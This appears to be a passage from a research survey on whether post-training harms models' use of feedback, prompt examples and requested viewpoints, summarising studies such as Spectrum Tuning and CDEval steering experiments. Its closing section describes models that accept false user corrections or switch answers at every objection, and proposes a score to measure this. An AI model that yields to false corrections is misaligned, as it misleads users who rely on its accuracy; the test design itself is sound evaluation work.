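All these models are post-trained, so extensive post-training doesn't prevent a model from finishing these tasks when the feedback is exact. But the scores include drafts that were correct before any feedback, and the tasks involve little reasoning, so the results don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 would do as well with corrections to a difficult proof.

The differences among the smaller models aren't due to better first drafts. Jiang, Liu and colleagues gave two models the same drafts to revise on 240 exact-length cases. When both models revised drafts by GLM-4 9B, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 85.4% of cases and GLM in 8.3%.

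Cupiał and colleagues also found that first-answer accuracy poorly predicted how well a model used feedback. In their tests with natural-language feedback, GPT-OSS-120B started ahead of Gemma 4 31B on olympiad maths, programming and linguistic puzzles, but Gemma usually gained much more and finished ahead. Results depended more on which model received the feedback than on which model wrote it.

Larger models can seem to benefit less from feedback because they have less room to improve. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested how well a large and a small model could improve flawed responses. On 1,000 naturally occurring examples, user feedback raised the large model's success rate from 70% to 89% and the small model's from 26% to 53%. The paper concludes that smaller models benefit far more, but feedback cut the large model's failure rate by 63% and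 the small model's by only 36%.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues found that 79–90% of failed conversations, depending on the type of requirement, contained an exact copy of an earlier draft. To test whether the earlier dialogue caused this repetition, they took cases where a model had begun to repeat itself and deleted that dialogue, keeping only the task, the current draft and the feedback on it.

On exact-length tasks, deleting the dialogue made the next draft much more likely to break the repetition, by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B. Final success rose much less, by 11 points to 22% for Llama and by 5 points to 8% for GLM. A model can therefore stop repeating itself and still fail to make the correction, so a test that counts only changed answers will overstate how well it uses feedback. On other tasks and models, deleting the dialogue sometimes made repetition worse.

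### Base and trained models with exact feedback

Jiang, Liu and colleagues also compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They gave each model the same drafts, changed only the target length, and recorded how many words it added or removed in a single revision. They drew a response curve for each model from 24 texts and confirmed it on another 48.

Across a range of requests to remove words, both base models barely changed the length of the text. Post-training largely fixed this in Llama and also brought the number of words it added closer to the number requested. Post-trained Qwen made fewer edits that moved the text further from its target length, but it more often left the length unchanged.

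Post-training therefore improved Llama's response to this kind of feedback, whereas MINT found the opposite for most of its pairs. But the improvement may have come from instruction tuning, and preference or reinforcement training may have added nothing or even reduced it.

The method can also distinguish a changed default from weaker sensitivity. Suppose a starting model follows length requests exactly, and two trained versions respond like this:

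| Request | Prefers longer texts | Half as sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Remove 20 words | Removes 10 | Removes 10 |
| Keep the length | Adds 10 | No change |
| Add 20 words | Adds 30 | Adds 10 |

A test with only requests for cuts would give the two versions the same score. The other requests show that the first version responds fully to each change in the request, but its output is always 10 words too long. The second version makes only half of each requested change. On a graph of actual change against requested change, a different default moves the whole line up or down, and weaker sensitivity makes the line flatter.

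A tester could run this test on the Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after DPO, using the same drafts and a range of requests to shorten or lengthen them. A program writes the feedback, so the test needs no teacher model and has no hidden answer to leak. It would show how DPO affected the model's use of instructions about length, but testing its use of corrections to reasoning would still require the test with explained maths mistakes.

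## Testing whether examples in the prompt can override learned habits

People often show a model what they want instead of explaining it. Someone who wants help with emails may paste in five old ones, and a company may include twenty complaints its staff have already sorted. A model can fail to use such examples, just as it can fail to use a correction.

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two uses of examples in a prompt. In capability elicitation, the examples bring out a skill the model already has. A base model may need three translated sentences in the prompt before it translates a fourth, but the examples don't change what the correct translation is. With in-context steerability, the examples carry new information, such as one person's tastes or the results of an unfamiliar random process, and the model has to override some of its learned predictions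 to use it.

### A traveller who likes stops

One of their tests uses synthetic data about flights. The prompt lists a simulated traveller's choices, each from a set of three flights, and the model has to predict the next one. In a sample prompt, the traveller turned down a nonstop flight that took 9 hours 50 minutes and cost $860. The traveller chose one with two stops that took 14 hours 36 minutes and cost $1,750. The prompt contains ten choices, and the number of stops differed between the flights in eight of them. All eight times, the traveller picked a flight with the most stops. These are the options for the eleventh choice:

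| Flight | Departure | Duration | Stops | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:04 PM | 7 h 40 min | 2 | $1,870 |
| 2 | 1:15 PM | 8 h 45 min | 1 | $1,480 |
| 3 | 6:20 AM | 4 h 54 min | 1 | $1,260 |

A model that relies on what most travellers want would predict flight 3, the fastest and cheapest, but the examples point to flight 1. The examples are strong evidence, because someone choosing at random would fit the pattern all eight times only about once in 1,600 tries. But a model's expectations can be nearly as strong. If it initially considered a taste for stops 1,000 times less likely than random choice, the ten examples would leave it favouring that taste over random choice by only 1.6 to 1.

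### Over 90 tasks, with and without post-training

The flight task belongs to Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks that Sorensen and colleagues built from over 40 sources. In many tasks, the model has to predict one person's survey answers, film ratings or judgements about hate speech. In others, it has to produce the next result from a biased coin or another haiku like the ones shown.

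The researchers compared the base and instruct versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, so their results reflect the combined effect of all post-training. They gave the base models a plain prompt with the labels "Description", "Input" and "Output". They tried each instruct model with this prompt and two chat formats, then kept whichever worked best. This was the plain prompt for Llama, and for Gemma and Qwen a chat prompt that described the outputs as coming from a possibly random process. Taking the best of three slightly favours the instruct models, so a bad template is unlikely to explain their lower scores. But Qwen's chat prompts had an empty reasoning section, so the results don't show how well it would do after thinking about the examples.

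They measured accuracy and loss. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the real answer, so lower is better. These are the numbers of comparisons in which the instruct model did significantly worse or better than its base model:

| Test | Comparisons | Instruct worse | No clear difference | Instruct better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, accuracy | 76 | 35 | 33 | 7 |
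| Steering, loss with fixed options | 75 | 61 | 11 | 3 |
| Steering, loss on free text | 144 | 117 | 25 | 2 |
| General skills, accuracy | 24 | 2 | 13 | 8 |

The published counts for the two accuracy tests add up to one less than the stated totals. Two of the seven improvements in steering came from predicting which chatbot answer a person would prefer, which is close to what preference training teaches.

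The general skills were measured on eight standard benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA, with examples in the same format. The instruct models scored better than the base models, so they could still follow a prompt full of examples. But their scores don't show that they used the examples as well as the base models did, because they may answer these questions better even without examples. To compare how much the examples helped, a tester should also measure each model without them.

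### Why loss rose more than accuracy

The flight task shows how far the two measures can diverge. The scores are averages over prompts with one to nine examples:

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, instruct | Loss, base | Loss, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.2% | 40.6% | 1.32 | 4.06 |
| Qwen3 14B | 43.7% | 40.8% | 1.29 | 2.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.0% | 40.2% | 1.45 | 1.41 |

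Accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks first, while loss also depends on its confidence. Suppose a model picks the right flight out of three 40% of the time, however confident it is. If it gives its choice a probability of 40% and each of the others 30%, its average loss is 1.09. If it gives its choice 98% and each of the others 1%, the loss is 2.77, and at 99.8% and 0.1% it is 4.15.

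A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues measured calibration error by grouping predictions by their probability and averaging the gap between that probability and how often the predictions were right. On the flight task, the gap grew from 4 to 27 percentage points for Gemma and from about 4 to 23 for Qwen. Llama's gap shrank from 7 to 4, and its loss hardly changed.

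The same pattern appeared on the other four multiple-choice tasks reserved for testing. The Gemma and Qwen instruct models had worse calibration than their base models on every task, and much higher loss. Llama's instruct model had better calibration on most of them, with loss close to the base model's. Averaged over all five tasks and all three families, the instruct models' loss was 2.2 times that of the base models, while their accuracy was only about 1% lower in relative terms. Most of the extra loss on these tasks therefore seems to come from overconfidence.

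Overconfidence still matters to anyone who relies on the probabilities, and it can keep an assistant from asking what the user prefers. But it is easier to fix than an inability to use examples. A tester can divide each model's log-odds by a constant, chosen on separate tasks to minimise that model's loss, and then compare the models again. If the difference disappears, the trained model ranked the answers about as well as the base model, and only its probabilities were too extreme.

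A model that gave each flight a probability of one third would have a loss of 1.10, lower than any of the six models' losses in the table. The base models may have given some probability to text that wasn't a flight number, which would raise their loss. Still, they were right only 41–44% of the time, against 33% for guessing, so they had little skill at this task for post-training to damage.

### Slower learning or a worse start

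Sorensen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may give models very strong priors that examples can't easily override. They also mention too much training on questions with a single right answer, and overfitting to benchmarks. Their scores can't be used to test the first idea, because they are averaged over every number of examples from one to a maximum, which ranged from 2 to 55 on the test tasks.

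Even a higher loss at every number of examples wouldn't settle it. Suppose each example multiplies the starting model's odds of the right answer by 3. One trained model starts with odds of 3 to 1 against that answer but learns at the same speed. Another starts at even odds, like the starting model, but each example has only half the effect on its log-odds. Their losses are:

| Examples | Starting model | Stronger prior | Half the sensitivity |
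|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Average, 1–4 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

Both trained models do worse than the starting model at every number of examples from one to four, and their averages are nearly equal. They differ in how many examples they need to reach a given loss. The model with the stronger prior always needs one more than the starting model, while the less sensitive model needs twice as many, so its gap grows as the target loss gets lower. A tester can therefore record the loss with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples, correct for overconfidence, and check whether the trained model needs a fixed number of extra examples or a multiple of the number the starting model needs.

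Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, fitted curves of this kind to real models. Their formula treats the model as weighing two explanations of the examples. After n examples, the odds of the explanation that fits them are

(ρ₊/ρ₋) · (P₊/P₋)^(Kn)

Here ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the prior probabilities of the two explanations, P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of an example under each explanation, and K is how much each example counts. They compared the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and concluded that instruction tuning had mainly changed the prior probabilities.

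Their experiments on small models trained from scratch on artificial data were less reassuring about preference training. Small amounts of supervised training, the method behind instruction tuning, mostly changed the prior. DPO also changed the probabilities the models gave to examples under every explanation, and with more DPO, all of the researchers' formulas fitted the learning curves less well. The formula is also an imperfect way to separate the causes, because curves with no Bayesian interpretation fitted the real models about equally well.

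Coin flips make the comparison cleaner because the right estimate after any series is easy to calculate. If every bias is equally likely at first, the probability that the next flip is heads after t flips is (1 + number of heads)/(2 + t). In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that every model they tested began with a preference for heads. Three example flips improved the estimates considerably, but even 100 didn't remove all the error. The researchers attributed most of the error to the models' priors and relatively little to how they updated.

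They also estimated how quickly each model discounts older flips. In their equation, the earlier counts of heads and tails shrink by a factor γ each time a new flip arrives. Over a long series, the latest flip then carries 1 − γ of the total weight:

| Model | γ, base | γ, instruct | Weight of latest flip, base | Weight of latest flip, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 | 12% | 53% |
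| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 0.31 | 51% | 69% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.91 | 31% | 9% |

The instruct versions of Llama and Gemma reacted more strongly to each new coin flip than the base versions did, but retained less from earlier flips. Gupta and colleagues interpret this as a greater tendency to switch behaviour. That would help a user whose wishes have just changed but hurt one who wants the model to work out a pattern from twenty examples. Mistral changed in the opposite direction, so these three pairs of base and instruct models don't establish a general effect of post-training.

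Model size can also matter. When *BayesBench* (2026) gave models one flip per turn, smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often moved too far towards 0% or 100%.

### Flipped and meaningless labels

An older method tests the prior by giving every example the wrong label. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, used classification tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Their prompts included 16 examples of each class, with positive reviews labelled "negative" and negative ones "positive". They scored the models' answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would score 0%, and one that guessed at random would score about 50%.

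When all the labels in the prompt's examples were flipped, Google's base model PaLM scored as low as 31% against the usual labels. Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version, never scored clearly below 50% at any of the three sizes tested. The examples could stop Flan-PaLM from favoring the usual labels, but they couldn't make it favor the flipped ones.

A second test by Wei and colleagues suggests why. It replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no connection to whether a review is positive, so the models had to learn what each label meant from the examples. Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM on this test, by 9.6% at the smallest size. Instruction tuning therefore improved the model's ability to learn labels from examples while also strengthening its existing associations. Using both flipped and meaningless labels is still useful for comparing two checkpoints. A model that does worse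 only on flipped labels probably has stronger existing associations, while one that also does worse on meaningless labels may have become less able to learn from examples.

This experiment tested instruction tuning, not preference or reinforcement training, and it doesn't show that all post-training has this effect. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, from the post-trained InstructGPT series, scored 90.3% with normal labels and 22.5% with flipped ones, so it followed the flipped labels more closely than PaLM did. The researchers didn't compare that series before and after instruction tuning because they couldn't tell whether GPT-3 and InstructGPT differed only in that respect.

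Wei and colleagues found that only large models could follow flipped labels, but later results on small models are mixed. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that examples alone can't make small models reverse the meanings of familiar labels, and cites work in which even hundreds of examples often failed. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested, including some with under 1.5 billion parameters, learned flipped labels on tasks such as hate speech detection. However, it measured whether examples improved performance, and a model can improve without following the flipped labels most of the time.

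The number of examples needed also depends on the habit they have to overcome. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* found that a model needed substantially more examples to flip sentiment labels than to adopt a persona. A tester who stops at 16 examples could therefore conclude that a model isn't learning when it is only learning slowly. A stated viewpoint can also steer a model without examples. Dierking and colleagues note that few studies have examined why deployed models respond only weakly to such steering.

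### Training that restores steerability

*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes an early fix for Flan-PaLM's problem, which is to train an instruction-tuned model on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels, so the model has to work out what each label means. The training included no flipped labels, but afterwards models of every size followed flipped labels much better. On some datasets they did far better than guessing, which they hadn't done on any dataset before symbol tuning.

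Training on the reversed task also works. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a task in which the model decides whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, but must answer "No" when it does. Examples in the prompt worked badly alone and much better when combined with fine-tuning. This doesn't show that the model became better at following other unexpected examples, because the training used the same flipped labels as the test.

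Sorensen and colleagues designed Spectrum Tuning to improve steerability in general. It starts from a base model and works as follows:

1. Pick a task from the training part of Spectrum Suite and shuffle its examples.
2. Put the examples one after another in a single text, with a description of the task at the start. Leave out the description 20% of the time.
3. Train the model to predict each output from everything before it. The inputs and the description don't count towards the loss, and neither does the first output if the description is missing.
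4. Go through the data only once, so that the model learns the spread of possible answers without memorising particular ones.

The model has only the description and any input when it predicts the first output, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the plausible answers. It can reduce its loss on later outputs by learning from the earlier examples. The main version used about 38,800 sequences, with 2,048 per update, for a total of only about 19 updates.

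The researchers tested the result on tasks from separate sources. Compared with the base models, the Spectrum-tuned models had lower loss in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy rose in three of the 15, fell in two and showed no clear change in ten. On free text, loss fell in four comparisons, rose in one and was about the same in 28.

Further experiments varied the starting model and the training. The table gives averages relative to the main version of Spectrum Tuning, so a loss below 1 or an accuracy above 1 would be an improvement on it:

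| Model | Multiple-choice loss | Multiple-choice accuracy | Free-text loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.19 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Instruct | 2.62 | 0.98 | 1.30 |
| Spectrum Tuning from base | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spectrum Tuning from instruct | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.05 |
| Base, trained on first outputs only | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Base, trained on general-skills data | 1.03 | 0.99 | 1.02 |

The instruct models recovered almost completely after Spectrum Tuning. Since this took so little training, the earlier post-training had probably made them overconfident without destroying their ability to use examples.

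The models in the last two rows scored nearly as well as the main version. One was trained only on first outputs, so it had no practice in using earlier examples. The other was trained on general-skills questions in the same format, with a tenth of the data. Most of the improvement over the base model's loss therefore seems to come from learning the format and giving sensible probabilities to the valid answers. Practice with examples did increase variety. After three examples, 100 samples from the main version contained 42 different valid answers on average, compared with 33 for the version trained only on first outputs.

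Results on individual tasks support both readings. On the flight task, the Spectrum-tuned models had losses of 1.08 to 1.12, about the same as guessing, and Llama's accuracy fell from 42% to 33%. Their predictions had become suitably uncertain but no better at identifying what the traveller wanted. In another task, the model predicted a person's next judgement about which numbers belong together, given that person's earlier judgements. Spectrum Tuning raised accuracy on this task from 64% to 70% for Gemma and from 63% to 69% for Llama.

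Spectrum Tuning from a base model doesn't produce a good chat assistant. Gemma trained this way scored 41% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, while the ordinary instruct version scored 81%. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that some developers may need separate models for chat and for steering, or a way to combine them when answering.

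## Testing whether the model can adopt a viewpoint it was trained against

A user can tell a model which viewpoint to take instead of giving examples. Someone preparing for a debate may want the case against their own position, and a manager may want advice that puts the team before the individual. A model trained to favour one side may no longer follow such instructions well.

Outsiders rarely know which views commercial post-training favoured, so comparing released models with their base models can't settle whether a model can still adopt a viewpoint it was trained against. In October 2026, Dierking and colleagues avoided this problem by training models towards one side of a disagreement. They saved copies during training and tested whether each could still take the other side.

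### Questions with two reasonable answers

They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two possible answers. GPT-4 wrote the questions and research students checked them. The questions cover six cultural dimensions that the psychologist Geert Hofstede described. One dimension runs from comfort with uncertainty to a preference for predictability, and one of its questions is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Another dimension concerns authority, and one of its questions is whether someone who disagrees with a team leader should defend their own view or defer to the leader's experience.

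For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of the model toward each side, which gave twelve runs per setting. In the training prompts, they asked the model to answer as it normally would and never told it to adopt a view. They excluded all questions about work and family from training, along with a third of the questions on the other five topics.

| Method | Models | How training favoured one side | What varied |
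|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 | That side's answer was the target | Number of steps |
| DPO | GPT-4.1 mini | That side's answer won every comparison | Number of steps, β |
| RLHF | Llama 3.1 | A reward model learned to prefer that side | Number of steps, β, share of flipped labels |

SFT is the method used for instruction tuning. As before, a larger β constrains the model less closely to the starting model. OpenAI had already post-trained GPT-4.1 mini, so its results show the effect of an additional round.

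The researchers measured a model's default, steerability and recognition. The default is the answer the model prefers when the prompt names no viewpoint. To test steerability, they stated a principle in the prompt, such as putting personal choice first, and told the model to follow it even against its own recommendation. To test recognition, they stated the same principle and asked only which answer fits it better.

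A question counts as steerable or recognised only if the model chooses correctly for both sides. A model that ignores the principle gives the same answer both times and scores zero, while independent coin flips would score 25%. A score near zero therefore means the model is repeating one answer rather than guessing at random.

### How fast the default and steerability changed

With SFT, all three models chose the trained side on nearly all the held-out questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. By the end of training, Llama chose the trained side by default 100% of the time. Its recognition had fallen from 76% to 11%, and its steerability from 88% to 0.9%.

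The results were almost the same on the two topics left out of training, with a default of 99% and steerability of 1% on both. The models had learned to favour a general value, not just particular answers. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) reports similar transfer in politics. Raising the reward for conservative arguments made three models' answers more conservative, even on political topics absent from training.

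The researchers also removed the answer options and had Llama respond in its own words. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the position it took from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. In this table, 7 means full agreement with the trained side in the third column, and with the opposite side in the fourth:

| Updates | Steerability with two options | Own words, no viewpoint given | Own words, told to take the opposite side |
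|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 4.00 | 6.28 |
| 48 | 27% | 5.54 | 5.94 |
| 1,314 | 0.7% | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| End of training | 0.9% | 6.09 | 5.12 |

After 48 updates, about a tenth of the first pass, Llama had lost most of its steerability on two-option questions but could still argue for the opposite side almost as well as before. After 1,314 updates, it picked the trained side's option on almost every question regardless of the instruction, but its written answers still leaned toward the side it was told to take. At the end, they leaned about half as far as they had originally. GPT-4.1 mini's written answers also stayed steerable through most of SFT. Their steerability declined only at the last two checkpoints, based on a sample of 75 answers per checkpoint.

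Two-option questions therefore detect the loss early, but they overstate it for someone who wants an essay. The damage was greatest on two-option questions, which is unsurprising because all the training used that format.

### A weaker tie to the starting model

The DPO results are the best evidence that a strong default and poor steerability are separate problems. GPT-4.1 mini's default became almost entirely one-sided at every β, but steerability and recognition stayed above 80% when β was 0.5 and fell below 25% when it was 20. A developer can therefore give a model a strong default and keep it steerable, and a tester who checks only the default can't tell the model trained at β = 0.5 from the one trained at β = 20.

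With RLHF, models answering two-option questions chose the trained side by default 52% of the time at a β of 5, 69% at 20, and between 86% and 96% at 50 and above. Steerability on these questions fell during training at every β, and fell faster at larger ones. In written answers, however, the models with the stronger tie were less steerable. When told which side to take, models trained with a β of 10 scored 4.31, while those trained with a β of 1,000 scored 5.38. Dierking and colleagues concluded that the loss of steerability in written answers tracked the length of training, not β.

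This may be because the penalty covered only the relative probabilities of the two listed answers, so nothing kept the rest of the model's output close to where it started. At a β of 10, the two answers together had only 19% of the model's probability, the lowest share at any setting. Depending on β, 7–34% of the RLHF models' written answers were also malformed, so part of the decline may come from general damage to the models.

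This also makes the two-option scores for RLHF less reliable, because they compare the probabilities of the letters A and B, which together averaged 41% or less at every β. The SFT result is more reliable because six of the twelve Llama models still assigned at least 80% of their probability to A and B, and none of those six had steerability above 0.9%.

To see what disagreement among human raters would do, the researchers flipped the preferred answer on a random share of the reward model's training questions. At a β of 1,000, these were the resulting defaults:

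| Flipped labels | Default on the trained side |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| 25% | 93% |
| 45% | 70% |

Flipping a quarter of the labels made no visible difference. The reward models still learned to prefer the majority's side as a general rule, scoring it higher on at least 83% of the held-out questions in every dimension. With 45% of the labels flipped, the typical reward gap between the two sides was 0.01 or less, and the reward models often favoured the minority's answer.

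### A stronger prior could produce the same scores

Steerability depends only on which answer is more likely, so a stronger prior alone can reduce it to zero, as in the earlier example with hints. Suppose a starting model favours whichever side the prompt requests by 20 to 1, and training multiplies the odds of one side by 150. The model then favours that side by 7.5 to 1 even when told to take the other. But switching the instruction still changes the odds by a factor of 400, as it did before training.

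The DPO results fit this explanation, since a smaller β should produce a smaller multiplier that an instruction can still overcome. The results fit less neatly in the five dimensions where Llama began with a clear preference, because steerability fell faster when training pushed against that preference. If every run had multiplied the odds by the same amount, steerability would have fallen more slowly in those runs, because the original preference would have made it easier to follow instructions for the side Llama originally preferred. But SFT pushes hardest on answers to which the model assigns low probability, so the runs against the original preference probably received a larger push.

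The researchers recorded the probabilities needed to tell a stronger prior from weaker sensitivity, but their measures use only which option was more likely.

### "Cannot" or "will not"

A model may fail to take a requested view because it can't tell which answer fits that view, or because it can tell but doesn't comply. Kabir (2025) raises the same question about refusals in *When Models Refuse*, asking whether a model that declines to argue a political position is following a safety rule, as people commonly assume, or lacks the internal representations needed to argue it.

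The recognition test was meant to show whether the trained models were unable to adopt a viewpoint or were able to but didn't. Recognition often fell at about the same rate as steerability, and the models failed the recognition test on most of the questions where they failed on steerability. On a smaller group of questions, they recognised the right answers but didn't follow the instructions. Dierking and colleagues concluded that the loss of steerability was mostly due to inability.

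Llama's final recognition score of 11% was below the 25% expected from coin flips, so the model was usually giving the same answer whichever principle it saw. It may have known which answer fitted the principle and still picked the one that training had favoured on similar-looking questions. Its written answers support this, because it could argue for the opposite side and so must have had some idea of what that side would say.

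A model can also be steerable on a question without passing the recognition test. Before training, Llama was steerable on 88% of questions and passed the recognition test on 76%, so on at least 12% it followed both instructions without passing the test.

The researchers' second dataset makes this clearer. They took questions from Pew Research Center surveys on which two groups held opposing majority views, such as very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans, and trained Llama towards one group's answers:

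| Stage | Politics, recognition | Politics, steerability | Religion, recognition | Religion, steerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13% | 46% | 14% | 42% |
| After SFT | 33% | 31% | 19% | 32% |
| After recognition training | 64% | 66% | 78% | 78% |

During SFT, steerability fell while recognition rose, so a loss of recognition can't explain why the model became harder to steer, at least on these questions. The religion test had only 50 questions, but the politics test had 374.

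### Repairing steerability without changing the default

The last row of that table shows the effect of the proposed repair. On CDEval, the researchers took the final Llama models from SFT and trained them only on recognition questions, using correct answers for both sides. Recognition rose to 94% and steerability to 95%, while the default stayed on the trained side for 90% of questions. That last figure was at least 92% in ten of the twelve models, but fell to 74% in one and 35% in another.

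The repair also worked on written answers. When told which side to take, the repaired models averaged 6.63 out of 7, compared with 6.28 before any training. That average excludes malformed answers, which made up 13% of the total. One model gave usable answers only 21% of the time, so anyone who tries this repair should also check general output quality.

The recovery doesn't prove that lost recognition had caused the problem. Dierking and colleagues point out that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so practice on one may carry over to the other. Recognition training also rewards the model for picking whichever answer matches the principle in the prompt, which is what it has to do when steered. The training may therefore have taught the model to attend to the principle again, without restoring any lost knowledge.

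Running the recognition training on a different dimension could test this. If practice with questions about authority made a model steerable on questions about uncertainty, relearning what each side believes about uncertainty could not explain the change.

Whatever the mechanism behind the loss, training on only 219–254 questions per dimension reversed it and left most of the models' defaults in place. A developer who wants a particular default could add such questions to training.

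### Training towards a chosen mix of views

Recognition training leaves the one-sided default in place. To change the default itself, the researchers propose stance-distribution matching. The developer chooses how often each view should appear, and training maximises the usual reward minus a penalty for departing from that mix. For two views, the ideal result is

odds = (odds under ordinary RLHF)^(1 − α) · (target odds)^α

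where α lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the strength of the penalty. If ordinary RLHF would favour one view by 99 to 1, the target is an even split and α is one half, the model favours that view by about 10 to 1. The relative probabilities of different answers within each view don't change.

A judge model rates the view in each sampled answer, and the penalty applies to the mix of views across all relevant questions. A model could therefore meet a target of an even split by always taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest.

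In the preliminary test, the researchers trained two models, each with a reward on one cultural dimension and a target mix of views on another. The default on the rewarded dimension rose from 43% to 97% in one model and from 82% to 91% in the other. On the other dimension, the KL divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 and from 1.12 to 0.67. The method can therefore train a model toward a reward and a mix of views at the same time, although neither model fully reached its target mix. These results cover only the models' defaults, so they don't show whether the method preserves steerability.

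### Whether ordinary post-training has this effect

The training in these experiments was far narrower than commercial post-training. Every SFT example favoured the same side, and none asked the model to follow a stated viewpoint. Commercial training usually includes many kinds of instructions. Each setting had only one run, and nobody appears to have repeated the study. The steering instructions were unusually forceful, so a casual request might stop working sooner. The study shows that one-sided training can make a model harder to steer, but it doesn't show how often ordinary post-training has this effect.

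Ordinary post-training changes default behaviour. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 unfinished sentences to the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model continued "The Heritage Foundation promotes..." in the voice of that conservative think tank, while the instruct model described the organisation from outside and listed its positions. Tam argues that the instruct model still represents partisan differences internally and that training has only disconnected them from its output. The sentences didn't ask either model to take a side, so the results show a change in default behaviour but don't show that the model became harder to steer.

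A default that hides disagreement also makes a model worse at predicting what people think when they disagree. *SimBench* (2025) compared 13 pairs of base and instruct models and found that the instruct models predicted people's answers better when most people agreed, but worse when opinions were widely spread.

Evidence on steering is more mixed. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had models rate how polite, intimate or offensive a text was, with or without a description of the rater's gender, age, race or education. They then compared these ratings with those of real people who fit the description. Adding the description improved the match for 10 of 11 base models but only 5 of 12 instruct models. This is only weak evidence of lost steerability, because the base models gained just 0.014 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, and the instruct models already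 matched people's ratings better by 0.077 without the descriptions.

The instruct models did respond to the descriptions. Black raters judged comments to be 0.052 more offensive than the average rater did, again on a scale from 0 to 1. Describing the rater as Black raised the instruct models' ratings by 0.080 and the base models' by only 0.005. The instruct models overshot, which Occhipinti and colleagues attribute to stereotypes. A model can therefore respond more to a description and still represent the group less accurately.

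Preference training seems to have made models easier to steer in an older comparison. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) asked Llama 2 models to write statements as people with particular opinions, and GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the requested opinion. The success rate was 81.1% for models with only SFT, 87.8% for those with DPO and 90.3% for those with RLHF. The SFT and DPO models both came from the Tülu 2 series, so comparing them is fairly close to a before-and-after test. The RLHF models had different training data from the others, and the study included no base models.

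RLHF improved steering more for opinions common among liberals and women than for those common among conservatives and men, and RLHF models expressed a narrower range of views within each persona. A model's default opinion barely predicted which side it was easier to steer towards. The side it already favoured was easier only 51.5% of the time, which is close to chance.

More recent commercial models also respond strongly to explicit instructions. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (May 2026), Bućan, Sočec and colleagues gave seven of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 70-question political test under twelve political personas. The persona explained 88% of the variation in economic scores and 93% in social scores, and the choice of model explained less than 3% of either. Under the most authoritarian persona, the average score for favouring liberty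 over authority fell from about 56 out of 100 to about 6.

The researchers chose personas that ranged from moderate to hardline and covered opposite ends of the political spectrum, so the large percentages are partly a result of the design. The models also had to choose from fixed answers. The results show that the models were still highly steerable after post-training, but the study didn't include versions from before post-training, so it can't show whether they used to be more steerable.

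A model's default position can also distort a measure of steerability. Most of the models started on the left. They moved an average of 52 points under the most right-wing economic persona and 38 under the most left-wing one, but they finished closer to the left-wing target (7.9 points away) than to the right-wing one (11.5 points away). A tester who reported only the distance moved would conclude that the models are easier to steer to the right, while one who reported only the final position would conclude the opposite.

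## Testing whether the model accepts true corrections and rejects false ones

A model that argues for any viewpoint on request is doing what the user asked. A model that accepts any fact on request is not, because users are sometimes mistaken. If it changes its answer at every objection, it isn't learning from the feedback. A test therefore needs false corrections as well as true ones, and the acceptance score combines them:

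acceptance score = share of true corrections accepted − share of false corrections accepted

Accepting a correction means giving the answer it supports, or dropping the old answer if the correction names no other. Suppose two models each receive 100 true corrections to wrong answers and 100 false corrections to right answers:

| Model | True corrections accepted | False corrections accepted | Answers changed | Acceptance score |
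|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 100 of 200 | 60 points |
| B | 50 | 50 | 100 of 200 | 0 points |

Both models change half of their answers, but A finishes with 160 right answers and B with 100, the number expected from random guessing.

Models that always or never change their answer also score zero, so a tester should report the two rates next to the score. The best balance between the rates depends on how often users' corrections are true. If 90% are true, a model that accepts 90% of true corrections and 90% of false ones ends up right 82% of the time, compared with 80% for A.

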